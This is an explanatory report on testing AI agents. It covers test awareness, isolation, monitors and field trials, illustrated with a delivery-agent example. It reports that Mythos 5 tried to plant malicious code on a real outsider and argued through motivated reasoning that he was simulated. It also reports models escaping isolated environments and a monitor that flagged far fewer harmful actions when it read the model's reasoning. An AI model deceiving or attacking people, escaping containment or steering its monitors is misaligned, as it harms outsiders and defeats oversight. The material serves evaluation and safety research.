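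This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough to block the original route. The position of the warnings may explain part of the difference. AISI put its warnings in a summary of earlier work, while Anthropic put its warning right before the next step. AISI points out that an operator would normally give such limits in the instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

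Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting weak arguments that let it carry on. In some answers, it argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. This argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

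### When a model recognises the test

A language model can respond to clues about its situation, which can distort a test in two ways. It may behave better than it would in use if it detects that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it treats the people around it as simulated, since it then has less reason to avoid harming them.

Suppose a model acts harmfully at rate *a* when it treats its surroundings as a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. It treats them as a test in a share *s* of test runs and a share *t* of real ones. If nothing else differs, then

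harm rate in testing − harm rate in use = (*s* − *t*)(*a* − *b*).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 1% of real ones, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2%, but the rate in deployment will be 9.9%.

Suppose a model does harm in 30% of the runs it treats as simulated and 1% of the others. If it treats half of the test runs and 1% of the real ones as simulated, testers will measure a harm rate of 15.5%, while the rate in use is only about 1.3%. Nearly a quarter of the harm in use will come from the few real runs it treats as simulated. Better testing won't remove that harm, because the error happens after release.

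Models also make this error outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model showed signs of treating its situation as simulated in 0.76% of internal use.

Two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, could already distinguish test scenarios from real use when asked, though the preview raised the subject less often unprompted. The 2026 measurements vary greatly between models. AISI built 100 simulated security exercises, each with an outsider the agent could attack to make progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be testing its conduct, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified that purpose 45% of the time.

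Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These newer Claude models also suspected that their conduct was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it likewise couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had affected the models' behavior.

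The rates depend heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 33% of runs, about a hundred times its rate in AISI's test. Much of the gap presumably comes from what the testers counted, since Anthropic included faking an identity and AISI's figure covers only the final step of an attack. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the network, or at least the people on it, as fake.

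More realism is therefore worth having, but the replays suggest that it won't change every model's behaviour. It altered Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. The internal research model was more sensitive. It never backed off when researchers replaced the real company's details with obviously fake ones, and always backed off when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

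AISI recommends treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote in its reasoning that the setting was simulated. This is sensible because models have made the same claim while attacking real people. Good conduct is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Testers should report results separately for runs with and without such suspicions, though a model's written reasoning may not reveal all of them.

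### From a sealed copy to consenting users

The van company can choose among four kinds of test for its delivery agent.

| Test | What it can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified isolation:** a copy of the booking system with no route out | Whether the agent can do the job, keeps to stated limits and gets worse after an update | How it copes with real people and changing websites |
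| **Realistic copy:** the same, with imitation websites and outsiders | Whether it tries to deceive or break into outsiders when this would help | Whether it would do the same without clues that the setting is artificial |
| **Limited live access:** real messages and approved sites, with monitoring | How it handles real services and requests | What it would have done without the monitor |
| **Field trial:** shopkeepers who agree to use it | Whether people check, correct or ignore its work, and whether it saves them time | Rare harms, and effects on people outside the trial |

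Before each run, engineers should check the isolation from the inside by trying to contact an outside computer of their own from every machine in the copied network. Anthropic's research model reached the internet through its target machines, which had access that the testers had overlooked. Even this check may not be enough with a capable agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) rightly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

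Testers can also give the agent fewer reasons to look for a way out of the test environment. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. When researchers gave the internal research model a working way to quit in replays, it always quit within four steps of finding that its target had gone. A clear scope, a task with a permitted solution and a working way to quit make a test safer, but also easier than real use, where requests may be impossible. The company should therefore test impossible requests too, but only in a copy whose isolation it has verified.

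A realistic copy is useful only if the agent finds it convincing. Messages from simulated shopkeepers can give the test away because another model writes them, so the company could use old emails from real shopkeepers, with names and addresses changed. It should also avoid telling the agent that everyone it meets is simulated, because if the isolation fails, the agent will have been falsely assured that nobody can get hurt.

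Testers should give agents only the live access a test needs. UK AISI had given its agents live access partly so that they could download tools, many of which it could have copied onto the isolated network beforehand. It paused its highest-risk tests after the incident. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening its internet controls, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test designs.

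A monitor should judge an agent's actions without relying on the agent's explanation of them. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that only reviews records afterwards also cannot stop an agent before it harms someone.

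The company could start in shadow mode, with the agent drafting replies to real emails but not sending them. Next, an employee could approve each message before it goes out. The employee would then be partly responsible for a clean record, like a safety operator in a van, so the company should count every message the employee blocked as a failure of the agent.

Field trials can show whether an agent is useful in practice. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that people vary in how they phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool, and that this variation can decide whether a deployment succeeds, yet standard tests treat it as noise. They cite a workplace study in which generative AI gave employees more tasks and more fragmented work instead of freeing up their time. Testing only the model's abilities would have suggested a productivity gain.

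Schwartz and Waters describe plans for a shared programme called FRAME, in which large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems and report how they used, adapted or abandoned them. Participants would get harmless substitutes for high-stakes tasks. This would protect them, but people may check an answer less carefully when nothing depends on it, so the results may not hold for the real tasks.

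The van company can run a smaller trial with real deliveries. The trial needs a wide range of shopkeepers more than a large number of messages. If one shopkeeper in 20 writes in a way that confuses the agent, a trial with 30 shopkeepers has a 21% chance of including none who do, even if each sends hundreds of requests. The company can also choose at random which shopkeepers get the agent first and compare how much time each group spends rearranging deliveries.

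Shopkeepers can consent to the trial only for themselves. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in AISI's test, and a supplier whom the delivery agent emails on a shopkeeper's behalf would not have agreed to the trial either. The company should at first let the agent write only to participants, even though this means the trial won't show how the agent treats strangers.
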